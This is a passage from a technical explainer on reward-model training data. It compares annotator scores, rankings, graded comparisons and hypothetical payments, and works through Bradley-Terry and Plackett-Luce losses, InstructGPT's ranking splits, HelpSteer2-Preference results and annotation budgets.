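| The same 6 people score all 4 responses | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 3 different people score each of 4 responses | 1.05 | 0.37 |

Adding responses hardly improves the estimate of the level. With three annotators, its error stays above 0.46 however many responses they score, because the same three annotators' offsets affect the scores. Adding annotators reduces both errors.

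The first and last rows both use 12 scores per prompt, but they suit different purposes. A developer who needs the gaps between responses' scores should have the same people score all the responses to a prompt, but one who needs only the overall level of scores for each prompt will do better with the scores spread over more people.

If the same three people score every prompt, their offsets also cancel when the developer compares the levels of two prompts. The difference between the two levels then has an error of 0.41, compared with 0.77 if a different three people score each prompt. The offsets don't cancel in a comparison with a fixed threshold, so a severe panel would still make a chatbot withhold too many responses.

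Developers can remove most of an annotator's offset by subtracting that annotator's average score. With scores for 100 random responses, this estimates the offset to within about 0.14 if the responses' true quality and the annotator's random error each have a standard deviation of 1. Responses must be assigned to annotators at random. An annotator who receives only the hardest prompts may give low scores because the responses are worse, and the correction will wrongly raise those scores. If assignment is random, dividing by the standard deviation of each annotator's scores also corrects for differences in how much of the scale annotators use.

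An offset of 0.8 may be too high for a trained panel, because the spread of the painting experts' averages implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. With three annotators per response, the error would then be 0.88 for the gap between two responses scored by different people, and 0.37 for the mean of four responses scored by the same people.

### Why ratings and comparisons disagree

Averaging doesn't help if people value different things when scoring than when comparing. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time, and 13 others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, then checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison.

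| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs and different results for about 60%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Most of the differences were cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

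The disagreement between ratings and comparisons is also no larger than the disagreement between people using one format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparison against the verdict of three others, with half credit if only one side had declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Two verdicts that each combine three people's judgments should agree more often than one person agrees with a verdict from three, so the format may still have some effect. Measuring that effect would require a second panel of raters, to show how often ratings disagree with other ratings.

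The disagreement between formats comes partly from close calls. The ratings of the two responses differed by 1.58 points on average where the formats agreed on a winner, and by 1.28 where they picked opposite winners. Even among ratings, those given to both responses side by side disagreed with those given separately on 58% of 500 pairs.

Annotators' explanations suggest how rating and comparing could lead to different judgments. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling", and neither response followed the instructions. Raters gave the short response a 4 and the long one a 2, mostly because the long one broke more of the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the long one, and one of them found the short one boring in comparison. Rating may encourage people to check a response against the instructions, while comparing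 may draw attention to how the responses differ. This is only an anecdote, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favour denser responses and comparers favour accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared the responses directly, a random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The rating-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were about 5 points with the rating-trained model and about 4 with the comparison-trained one.

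Each format therefore favoured the reward model trained on it, but the advantage was about 6 points in one case and less than 1 in the other. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the effect remained after the researchers converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the loss doesn't explain it. A developer who compares two collection formats should test the results in both, since a test in only one could favour the model trained on that format.

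### Scores as anchors for a ranking

Bansal's experiment can't separate the effect of the format from differences between the two groups of people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same experts judge the same paintings both ways. Their dataset, PPaint, has 150 paintings in three categories of 50, with five experts for each category. The experts first scored every painting in their category on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on the same criteria, with ties allowed.

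The experts agreed more with one another when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. Agreement was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

But the comparisons took about 108 expert-hours, while the scores took about 7. For each criterion, each expert compared a painting with others about 24 times but gave it only one whole-number score. Any ranking built from so many judgments would be steadier and have fewer ties.

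The paper claims to rule this out with controls that equalise the number of judgments and annotators, but the judgment control doesn't equalise the number of judgments. It converts the scores into results for the same 612 pairs, which reuses each score about 24 times. On those pairs, agreement beyond chance was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores, where 1 is perfect. This supports the claim that annotators agree more when they compare a given pair than when they score it, but doesn't show that comparisons are the better use of a fixed number of annotation hours.

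A rough calculation suggests that scoring would take much less time than comparisons for the same reliability. The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.739 when they compared paintings and 0.621 when they scored them. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how averaging over more people improves reliability, about nine scorers would match five comparers. Nine scorers for each type of painting would take about 13 hours, instead of 108 for the comparisons. This assumes that the extra experts would agree with each other as well as the original ones did. Fewer comparisons might also have been enough, since the ranking stabilised well before 612 pairs in a test with a language model's judgments.

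The scores were also needed to put the comparisons on a common scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues picked up to six paintings for each combination of type and criterion, two each with scores near 2, 3 and 4, on which the experts agreed most closely. They fitted the comparisons while pulling these anchors towards their average scores. They then converted each painting's fitted value q into a score from 1 to 5:

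$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq+b)$$

where the anchors determine a and b. The comparisons thus settle most of the order, and a few reliable scores settle what the numbers mean.

To test this, the researchers fitted the data with two methods, Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without. These figures only compare the two estimates with each other, so they don't show how accurate either is. Both methods used the same anchors, which would bring their scores closer together even if the anchors were wrong. The anchors barely affected the order, and the two methods' rankings were nearly identical with or without them.

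A few anchors would have been enough to set the scale, but experts had to score every painting first to find the ones they agreed on. Chat data would need anchors for every prompt, unless cross-prompt comparisons connected the prompts.

### Asking people what they would pay

Score gaps may still not be comparable across prompts, because a medical error and a clumsy rhyme are rated on the same five-point scale. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, instead asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one.

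Their reason is an impossibility theorem, which shows that no algorithm using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always find the model a developer prefers. For example, one language model might be better on a medical question and another better on a request for a poem. A developer who cares more about medicine and one who cares more about poetry would agree on which response is better in each case. Their comparison data would be identical, so any training algorithm would choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons across prompts, and asking the developers to choose between combined answers to both prompts would reveal their different preferences.

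Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators and collected more than 25,000 payment judgments on existing chatbot conversations. The annotators ranked two responses and entered the most they would pay for the better one, though no money changed hands. For some of the data, they instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement that was assigned a value of 1. The annotators reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation so that people who named large sums didn't dominate.

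The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected a preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods chose differently in 48 cases, of which the payment method got 44 right and DPO got 16 right. Both counted as right when the annotator had no preference.

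This is good evidence that payments contain information about importance that the choices leave out, though the choices alone were enough in about five cases out of six. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the difference may look larger than it would in a fresh test.

Training a chatbot on the full dataset produced weaker evidence. On unseen pairs, the payment-trained model and the DPO model favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% for the payment-trained model and 52.8% for the DPO model. The payment-trained model did better on pairs that differed in substance and worse on pairs that differed in style, which would be expected if payments direct training towards important improvements.

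On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the payment-trained model won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model 3.8%. The difference is only 2.1 percentage points, though Whitfill and Slocum describe it as almost 55% more wins. Both models nearly always lost, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance test for the difference.

The results also depend heavily on the penalty strength β. These figures show how often each model favoured the preferred response on unseen pairs:

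| β | DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% |

At 0.25, both models did worse than guessing. The payment method never did worse than DPO in this experiment, but its advantage ranged from 0 to 15 points, so the results don't give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

Hypothetical payments may also be inaccurate. Whitfill and Slocum argue that stated and real payments are usually similar. If people exaggerate all their payments by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes the error. But if they exaggerate more for prompts that sound serious, the gaps will be wrong in the comparisons that payments are meant to improve. An annotator may have no use for the answer to a stranger's medical question, so the instructions should specify whether annotators should state what they would pay for themselves or for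 the person who asked.

The data also don't show that people name consistent prices. Only one annotator judged each training pair, and on a small separate set annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging a given pair, not for the sizes of the gaps across different pairs, and one payment per pair isn't enough to separate the noise from the gaps.

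### What a graded comparison measures

Graded comparisons are the most common way to record strength, since annotators only have to choose "slightly better" or "significantly better" instead of "better". The difficulty is turning these words into numbers. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The grade then becomes a label Z of 0.75 in the usual loss:

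$$\mathcal{L} = -Z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

This loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals the label Z, so a label of 0.75 pulls the gap between the two rewards towards log 3, or about 1.10. A tie is labelled 0.5, which pulls the gap towards zero. Ordinary training uses only labels of 0 and 1, which always push the two rewards further apart.

The method assumes that the mean label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer A. On that assumption, more grades give less noisy data. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Forced choices produce labels of 1 and 0 with a variance of 0.16. If annotators instead call a tie (labeled 0.5) 40% of the time and choose A the other 60%, the mean is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. Estimating the share equally well would take 2.7 times as many forced choices.

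Liu and colleagues tested this on two small language models, using a larger reward model to simulate the labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a reward model benchmark that they didn't use in training.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Ties allowed | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

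Most of the gain came from allowing ties. Two more grades added less than a point for one model and almost nothing for the other. In a second experiment with a fixed number of labels, replacing a quarter of the labels that named a winner with ties did no harm on this benchmark, which suggests that developers shouldn't discard ties. Training on ties alone failed completely, because the reward model can fit them by giving every response the same reward.

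Human annotators may not satisfy the assumption, which the simulated annotators satisfied by design. To use the proposed wording properly, annotators must predict how other people would choose, and someone with unusual tastes may predict badly. If annotators choose "slightly better" whenever they feel unsure, the labels will be biased, and collecting more data won't remove the bias.

Even when accurate, these labels measure agreement, not importance, so an obvious typo can look as serious as an obvious medical error. A grade measures importance only if the instructions define it that way, for example by describing "significantly better" as a difference that would change what the user does.

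| Method | What the number represents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score | Level and gaps | Personal offsets, and ties at the top of the scale |
| Grade defined by agreement | The share of people who would prefer the response | A trivial but obvious fault looks important |
| Grade defined by importance | A rough gap | One grade covers gaps of very different sizes |
| Payment | A gap that may be comparable across prompts | Hypothetical, and tested with only five annotators |

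For a developer who needs only the gaps in quality between responses, a graded comparison is usually the best addition. The annotator sees both responses together, so a personal tendency to rate everything high or low cancels out, and grading requires no further reading. Payments are worth testing when a few prompts matter far more than the rest, because a fixed set of grades can't show that one improvement is worth a hundred times another. Neither method measures how good a response is on its own, so a developer who needs a threshold must collect scores or ask for comparisons with a fallback.

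When annotators both rank and score, the order of the tasks matters. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) had ten people score two charts for readability, precision and appearance before choosing between them. The scores served only to focus attention on these qualities. Scoring first might also commit people to a preference before they see the charts together, and the study didn't test the reverse order. Scoring after the comparison lets annotators correct scores that contradict their ranking, but the scores are then no longer independent evidence for that ranking.

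If scores are needed only to find the level, and comparisons already give the gaps between responses in points on the scale, annotators need to score only one response per prompt. With the earlier noise and offsets, the error is 0.74 when three annotators score one response and 0.54 when they score all four, so a quarter of the scoring gives an error about a third larger. A response from the middle of the ranking is the best choice, because its score is least likely to hit either end of the scale.

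## Fitting one reward model to rankings and scores

A developer can fit a reward model to rankings by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair of items in each ranking, or by maximising the Plackett-Luce probability of each whole ranking. If annotators also gave scores, these need their own loss term or training stage.

### Splitting a ranking or keeping it whole

For responses ranked from y₁ (best) to y_K (worst), with rewards r₁ to r_K, the two losses are

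$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

If the egg answers have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, three of the six pairs have a gap of 1, two a gap of 2 and one a gap of 3. Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives 0.731³ × 0.881² × 0.953 = 0.289, but the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is 0.313.

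The two numbers differ because 0.289 is the chance that six separate comparisons would all agree with this ranking. With these rewards, separate comparisons form a cycle 28% of the time, which a ranking cannot do. Excluding the cycles doesn't correct the product, because this order makes up 40% of the cycle-free results, not 31%.

### Why splitting still finds the right rewards

Under the Plackett-Luce model, an annotator fills the ranking from the top, so the order of answers B and C is decided when the annotator picks one of them. The odds of picking B rather than C are e^{r_B} to e^{r_C}, whatever other answers remain. B therefore ranks above C with probability σ(r_B − r_C), just as in a separate comparison.

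Zhu and colleagues complete the argument. If B beats C with true probability p and the reward model predicts q, the average loss on that pair is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the true choice, which training can't change, and the second term is zero only when q = p. The true rewards minimise the average loss on every pair at once, so they also minimise the total. Pairs from one ranking share the annotator's mistakes, but this only makes the estimate noisier. It doesn't change the rewards that the estimate approaches as data accumulate.

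The argument can fail if the developer keeps only some of the pairs. A developer might keep only neighbours in the ranking to remove redundant pairs, or only the best and worst to get clear contrasts, but both choices distort the gaps. The table shows the gap between A and D that the kept pairs imply when the true gap is 3.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Implied gap between A and D |
|---|---|
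| All six | 3.00 |
| The best response and a random other one | 3.00 |
| Neighbours only | 1.57 |
| The best and the worst only | 5.58 |

Using only pairs of neighbours from each ranking understates the gap between A and D, because the two are neighbours mostly when one of them landed in an unusual place. Keeping only the best and worst responses overstates the gap, because A often comes first with D last and the reverse hardly ever happens. Pairing the best response with a random other one causes no error, because D is as likely to be drawn when A is best as A is when D is best.

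Both methods work with incomplete rankings. If an annotator orders only the top three of nine responses, the joint loss uses only the first three factors, and splitting uses the 21 pairs that contain at least one of the top three. If the annotator ties C and D at the bottom, the joint loss can add the probabilities of the two possible orders, which is the same as dropping the last factor.

### How much the joint likelihood gains

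Zhu and colleagues prove that with n rankings, the error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their bound for the joint method contains an extra factor of K², which would seem to favour splitting, but they attribute it to a loose proof. With enough data the joint method has the smaller variance, because it is the maximum-likelihood estimate. For the split method, the variance approaches

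$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[GG^{\top}]\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

where G is the gradient of one ranking's summed pair losses and Σ is their average curvature.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, but one can calculate it for equally good responses. Apart from its sign, the gradient for each response is then the number of responses it beats minus (K − 1)/2. A ranking of K responses split into pairs therefore gives the same precision as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) independent pairs.

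| K | Joint, pair equivalents | Split, pair equivalents | Information lost by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 4% |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 6% |
| 5 | 5.43 | 5.00 | 8% |
| 7 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 11% |
| 9 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 12% |

The loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. It is somewhat larger when the responses differ in quality. If we know the egg answers' rewards except for a common factor that scales all the gaps between them, splitting a ranking of four loses 10% of the information about that factor instead of 6%.

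Zhu and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern. They drew the true reward weights and the responses' features at random, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both models. Both fits approached the true weights. The joint fit had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. But the rankings came from the Plackett-Luce model, which gives the joint method ideal conditions.

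When that model is wrong, splitting can be better. In the earlier case of one long answer and two nearly identical short ones, a joint fit to full rankings gave the short answers a lead of 0.69 instead of 0.41. Splitting gives 0.41, because each short answer is above the long one in 60% of the rankings. Splitting fits only these shares, so it doesn't depend on how the other responses affect the order. With lists of four or five, this protection is probably worth the 6 to 8% of information that splitting loses.

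### What the convergence proofs leave out

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r = θ·φ(x, y), and that training adjusts only the weights θ. This corresponds to training the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest, but developers usually train all the layers. For such nonlinear rewards, the error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data the developer collects. Zhu and colleagues show that the true rewards still minimise the average split loss if the network can represent them, but training may not find them, and other solutions may fit equally well.

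The bounds also cover only the directions in which the compared responses differ. In one example with four possible responses, annotators compare the first and second almost every time, and the second and third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the worse response, and when it does, the developer chooses a response whose true reward is at least 1 below the best. More comparisons between the first two responses don't correct the mistake.

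As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose choosing by a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts more from a response's reward when the data contain little information about it. They see the penalty for moving away from the starting model as a practical version of the same idea. Neither the split nor the joint loss provides this protection, so fitting the reward model carefully can't make up for comparisons that leave out an important kind of response.

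### How InstructGPT's developers fitted their rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known use of splitting rankings into pairs. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. This gives 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but by the calculation above they are equivalent to at most 120,000 to 360,000 independent pairs.

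The developers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass updates the model on the same response up to eight times. The developers then put all the pairs from a prompt into one training example and divided their summed loss by the number of pairs. The model now processed each response once, and the overfitting stopped. Accuracy on held-out data improved considerably, and training took much less computation because the model processed nine responses instead of 36 pairs.

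Dividing the loss by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, whether it has four responses or nine. This discards information, and it is a separate decision from putting all of a prompt's pairs in one training example. When the responses are equally good, the ideal weight for a ranking's average pair loss is the number of separate pairwise comparisons that would carry as much information as the ranking.

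| Weighting | Relative weight of a ranking of four and a ranking of nine | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per prompt | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| Ideal weights | 1 to 3 | 100% |
| Equal weight per pair | 1 to 6 | 94% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of rankings of each length and compares each weighting with the best that splitting can achieve. If annotators become less consistent towards the bottom of long lists, the ideal weights move closer to equal weight per prompt. If every ranking has the same length, there is no need to choose how to weight different lengths.

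InstructGPT's annotators also rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as part of the evaluation. The reward model's loss uses only pairs of ranked responses. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all rewards by one constant so that the average reward for answers written by annotators was 0.

### Adding scores to the loss

The most direct way to use scores is to add a squared-error term to the ranking loss. For one prompt, with a score s_i for each response, the combined loss is

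$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(s_i-a-c\,r_i\big)^2$$

The numbers a and c, which are the same for all prompts, convert rewards into points on the scoring scale. The second term determines each prompt's reward level, which the ranking term does not. If annotators score only one response per prompt, the second sum contains only that response.

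The weight λ should reflect how noisy the scores are. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, setting λ = 1/(2τ²) makes the squared error a proper log-likelihood. If τ is one point, λ is 0.5. If each s_i is the mean of three people's scores, the noise variance falls to a third and λ rises to 1.5, provided the annotators' personal offsets have already been removed.

Suppose an annotator ranks the egg answers A, B, C, D but gives them scores of 4, 5, 1 and 1. The ranking places A above B, while the scores place B above A. With a = 0 and c = 1, the loss is smallest at these rewards:

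| Answer | Score | Noise 0.5 (λ = 2) | Noise 1 (λ = 0.5) | Noise 2 (λ = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.17 | 4.52 | 5.17 |
| B | 5 | 4.85 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| C | 1 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| D | 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

B stays ahead of A if the scores are precise, but A moves ahead, as in the ranking, if they are noisy. With noise of one point, the two are nearly tied, which is reasonable because the scores and the ranking disagree about them. The ranking also separates C from D, which have the same score. The mean reward equals the mean score, 2.75, at every noise level. In a real reward model, these four rewards can't be set freely, because the same weights determine the rewards for every other prompt, but training on this prompt moves them toward these values.

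A developer can easily get the balance wrong in two ways. The first is to fix c at 1 without checking it. If people prefer the higher-scored response 88% of the time when the scores differ by four points, their choices imply a reward gap of 2, so c should be 2. With c fixed at 1, the scores pull the gap towards 4, which implies a 98% preference. The second is to replace the joint loss with the average pair loss without changing λ. For four equally good responses, this gives the scores 3.6 times too much influence relative to the ranking.

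The formula also treats the ranking and the scores as independent evidence. If an annotator misreads C and so ranks and scores it too low, the loss counts the same mistake twice. Having different people rank and score would avoid this, but then two people would have to read each response. A simpler precaution is to lower λ to the value at which the reward model best predicts new judgments.

Squared error also misreads scores at the end of the scale. An excellent answer and a merely very good one may both get a 5, and the squared error then pulls their rewards together. A threshold model avoids this by giving the probability of each score directly:

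$$P(s_i \ge k) = \sigma(c\,r_i - t_k), \qquad k = 2,\dots,5$$

The thresholds t₂ to t₅ replace a. A 5 now means only that the reward is probably above the highest threshold, so the ranking can separate two responses that both score 5. Replacing the squared-error term with the logarithm of these probabilities gives a joint statistical model of rankings and scores, with no separate λ to choose. Each annotator can also have an offset that shifts all four thresholds. Estimating these extra parameters requires enough scores from each annotator, so squared error may still work better in a small collection.

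### Putting strength into a pairwise loss

Developers who collect graded comparisons don't need a separate term. Meta added a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss for Llama 2, which depends on how much better the preferred response is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, propose using the grade as a multiplier instead. With g for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the two losses are

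$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(g-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(g)$$

Wang and colleagues set m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and calculate the resulting losses:

| Gap g in the reward model | Annotator's grade | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
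| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays high for a correctly ordered pair until the gap between its two rewards is well above the margin. The scaled loss is largest for pairs that raters graded as strongly different and the reward model puts in the wrong order. Multiplying a pair's loss by m has the same effect as including the pair in the data m times.

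The margin loss also changes what the rewards mean. If 88% of people prefer A and everyone answers "slightly better", the ordinary loss gives a gap of 2, which matches the 88%. The margin loss gives 2.88, which would normally mean 95%. The scaled loss gives the ordinary gap when both sides use the same grades. Otherwise, the gap that minimises it is

$$g = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\bar m_A}{\bar m_B}$$

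where p is the share of people who prefer A, and m̄_A and m̄_B are the average grades given by those who prefer A and those who prefer B.

In the earlier example of a dangerous dose error, only 55% of annotators prefer the better answer. If they grade their preference 3 and the other 45% grade theirs 1, the gap rises from 0.2 to 1.3. An obvious typo, where 99% prefer the better answer, still gets a gap of 4.6, even if everyone grades the difference as slight. With only three grades, the second logarithm can add at most log 3, or 1.1.

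### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference is a rare direct test of scores and comparisons because annotators judged the same responses in both formats. It uses NVIDIA's existing HelpSteer2 dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. For each prompt, three to five annotators scored both responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie.

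The two kinds of judgment largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Annotators who have just scored two responses tend to choose consistently with their scores, so agreement would probably be lower if one group scored the responses and another compared them. When two responses tied on the five-point helpfulness scale, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons separated many responses that the scores did not.

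Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two responses.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five scores | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
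| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then comparisons with ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scores converted to pairs, scaled loss | 92.9 |
| Comparisons with scaled loss, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

Training on scores alone worked about as well as training on comparisons alone once the comparison loss used the grades. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in it. Training on scores first and then on comparisons gave the best result, 0.7 points above scores alone.

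That gain is too small to show whether collecting both is worthwhile. With 2,985 tasks and an accuracy of 93%, each figure has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also chose each model's learning rate and final checkpoint by its RewardBench result, which biases the figures upward. They later found that 42 of their prompts overlapped with RewardBench prompts, under a broad definition that counts any shared run of seven words. Retraining the best combination without those prompts gave 93.3, only 0.3 above the original regression model.

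The formats also used different amounts of data. The comparison models learned from 6,766 pairs, because Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with an overall tie (22%) and those on which annotators disagreed widely (10%). Keeping the widely disputed pairs lowered the best RewardBench result from 93.7 to 92.7. But RewardBench tests only the order of responses, and a Bradley-Terry model needs disagreement and near-ties to estimate the gaps between them. The same filtering may therefore not help a developer who needs those gaps.

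Converting scores into pairs worked less well than asking for comparisons. As a second stage of training, the converted scores gave 92.9, no better than the regression model they started from, while real comparisons gave 93.7. The difference was clearer when Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot directly with DPO and tested it on Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
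|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on real comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on scores converted to pairs | 32.6 | 47.7 |

Training on scores converted into pairs lowered both results. Training on real comparisons raised one result and lowered the other, Arena-Hard, though that drop was within the margin of error. A developer who already has scores should therefore fit a regression to them before considering converting them into pairs.

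The order of the two stages also determines what the final reward means. After the regression stage, a reward is a predicted helpfulness score, usually between 0 and 4, and can be compared with a threshold. The second stage trains on rankings, and its loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the rewards. In the best model, which also extrapolated the weight changes from the second stage, rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Two-stage training therefore suits a developer who wants to rank responses, but one who needs a threshold should keep the score term in the loss throughout or keep the regression model as a separate filter.

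### Training the language model on rankings directly

DPO can use whole rankings too, with its usual reward in the Plackett-Luce formula:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\big(\pi(y_k\mid x)/\rho(y_k\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\big(\pi(y_j\mid x)/\rho(y_j\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

The exact reward also includes a term that is very hard to calculate, but this term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels for any K. With K = 2, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

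The same choice therefore arises between keeping the ranking whole and splitting it into pairs. If the rewards can match people's preferences, the calculations for reward models give a rough estimate of the benefit of keeping it whole. For equally good responses, the joint loss should extract about 6% more information from a ranking of four than training on all its pairs would, and about 14% more from a ranking of nine. A study that gives one method pairs and another full lists can show a much larger difference, because the lists contain more responses and more judgments. A comparison isolates the effect of the loss only if both methods learn from the same rankings.

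Grades can enter DPO through the margin and scaled losses. Wang and colleagues compared both with ordinary DPO, but their results don't show that grades helped. Scaled DPO did best of the three, which they took as evidence for modelling the strength of preferences, but it scored 41.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0 against 40.4 for ordinary DPO, with a standard error of about 1.7 on each score, and 52.9 against 52.8 on Arena-Hard.

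The training method made a much larger difference. With their best reward model, Wang and colleagues reached 58.6 on Arena-Hard using PPO and 85.0 using REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE sampled four new responses to each prompt and compared each one's reward with the average of the other three. The reward model could score new responses as the chatbot improved, whereas DPO learned only from the original pairs.

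## Splitting the budget, running a pilot and checking the result

A developer usually has a fixed amount of annotators' time, so the useful comparison between formats is how much information each provides per hour.

### What an hour of annotation buys

Suppose an annotator takes 40 seconds to read each response and 10 seconds to make each comparison while sorting. A pair needs one comparison and takes 90 seconds. A ranking of four needs up to five comparisons and takes up to 210 seconds, and a ranking of nine needs up to 19 and takes up to 550 seconds. The table shows how much information each format yields per hour, measured in pair equivalents. One pair equivalent is the information in one independent comparison of two equally good responses. The last two columns assume that annotators become less consistent with each choice as they move down the list.

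| K | Prompts per hour | No decline | 10% less consistent per choice | 30% less consistent per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 24 | 56 | 51 | 44 |
| 4 | 17 | 66 | 55 | 41 |
| 5 | 13 | 72 | 56 | 37 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 81 | 46 | 22 |

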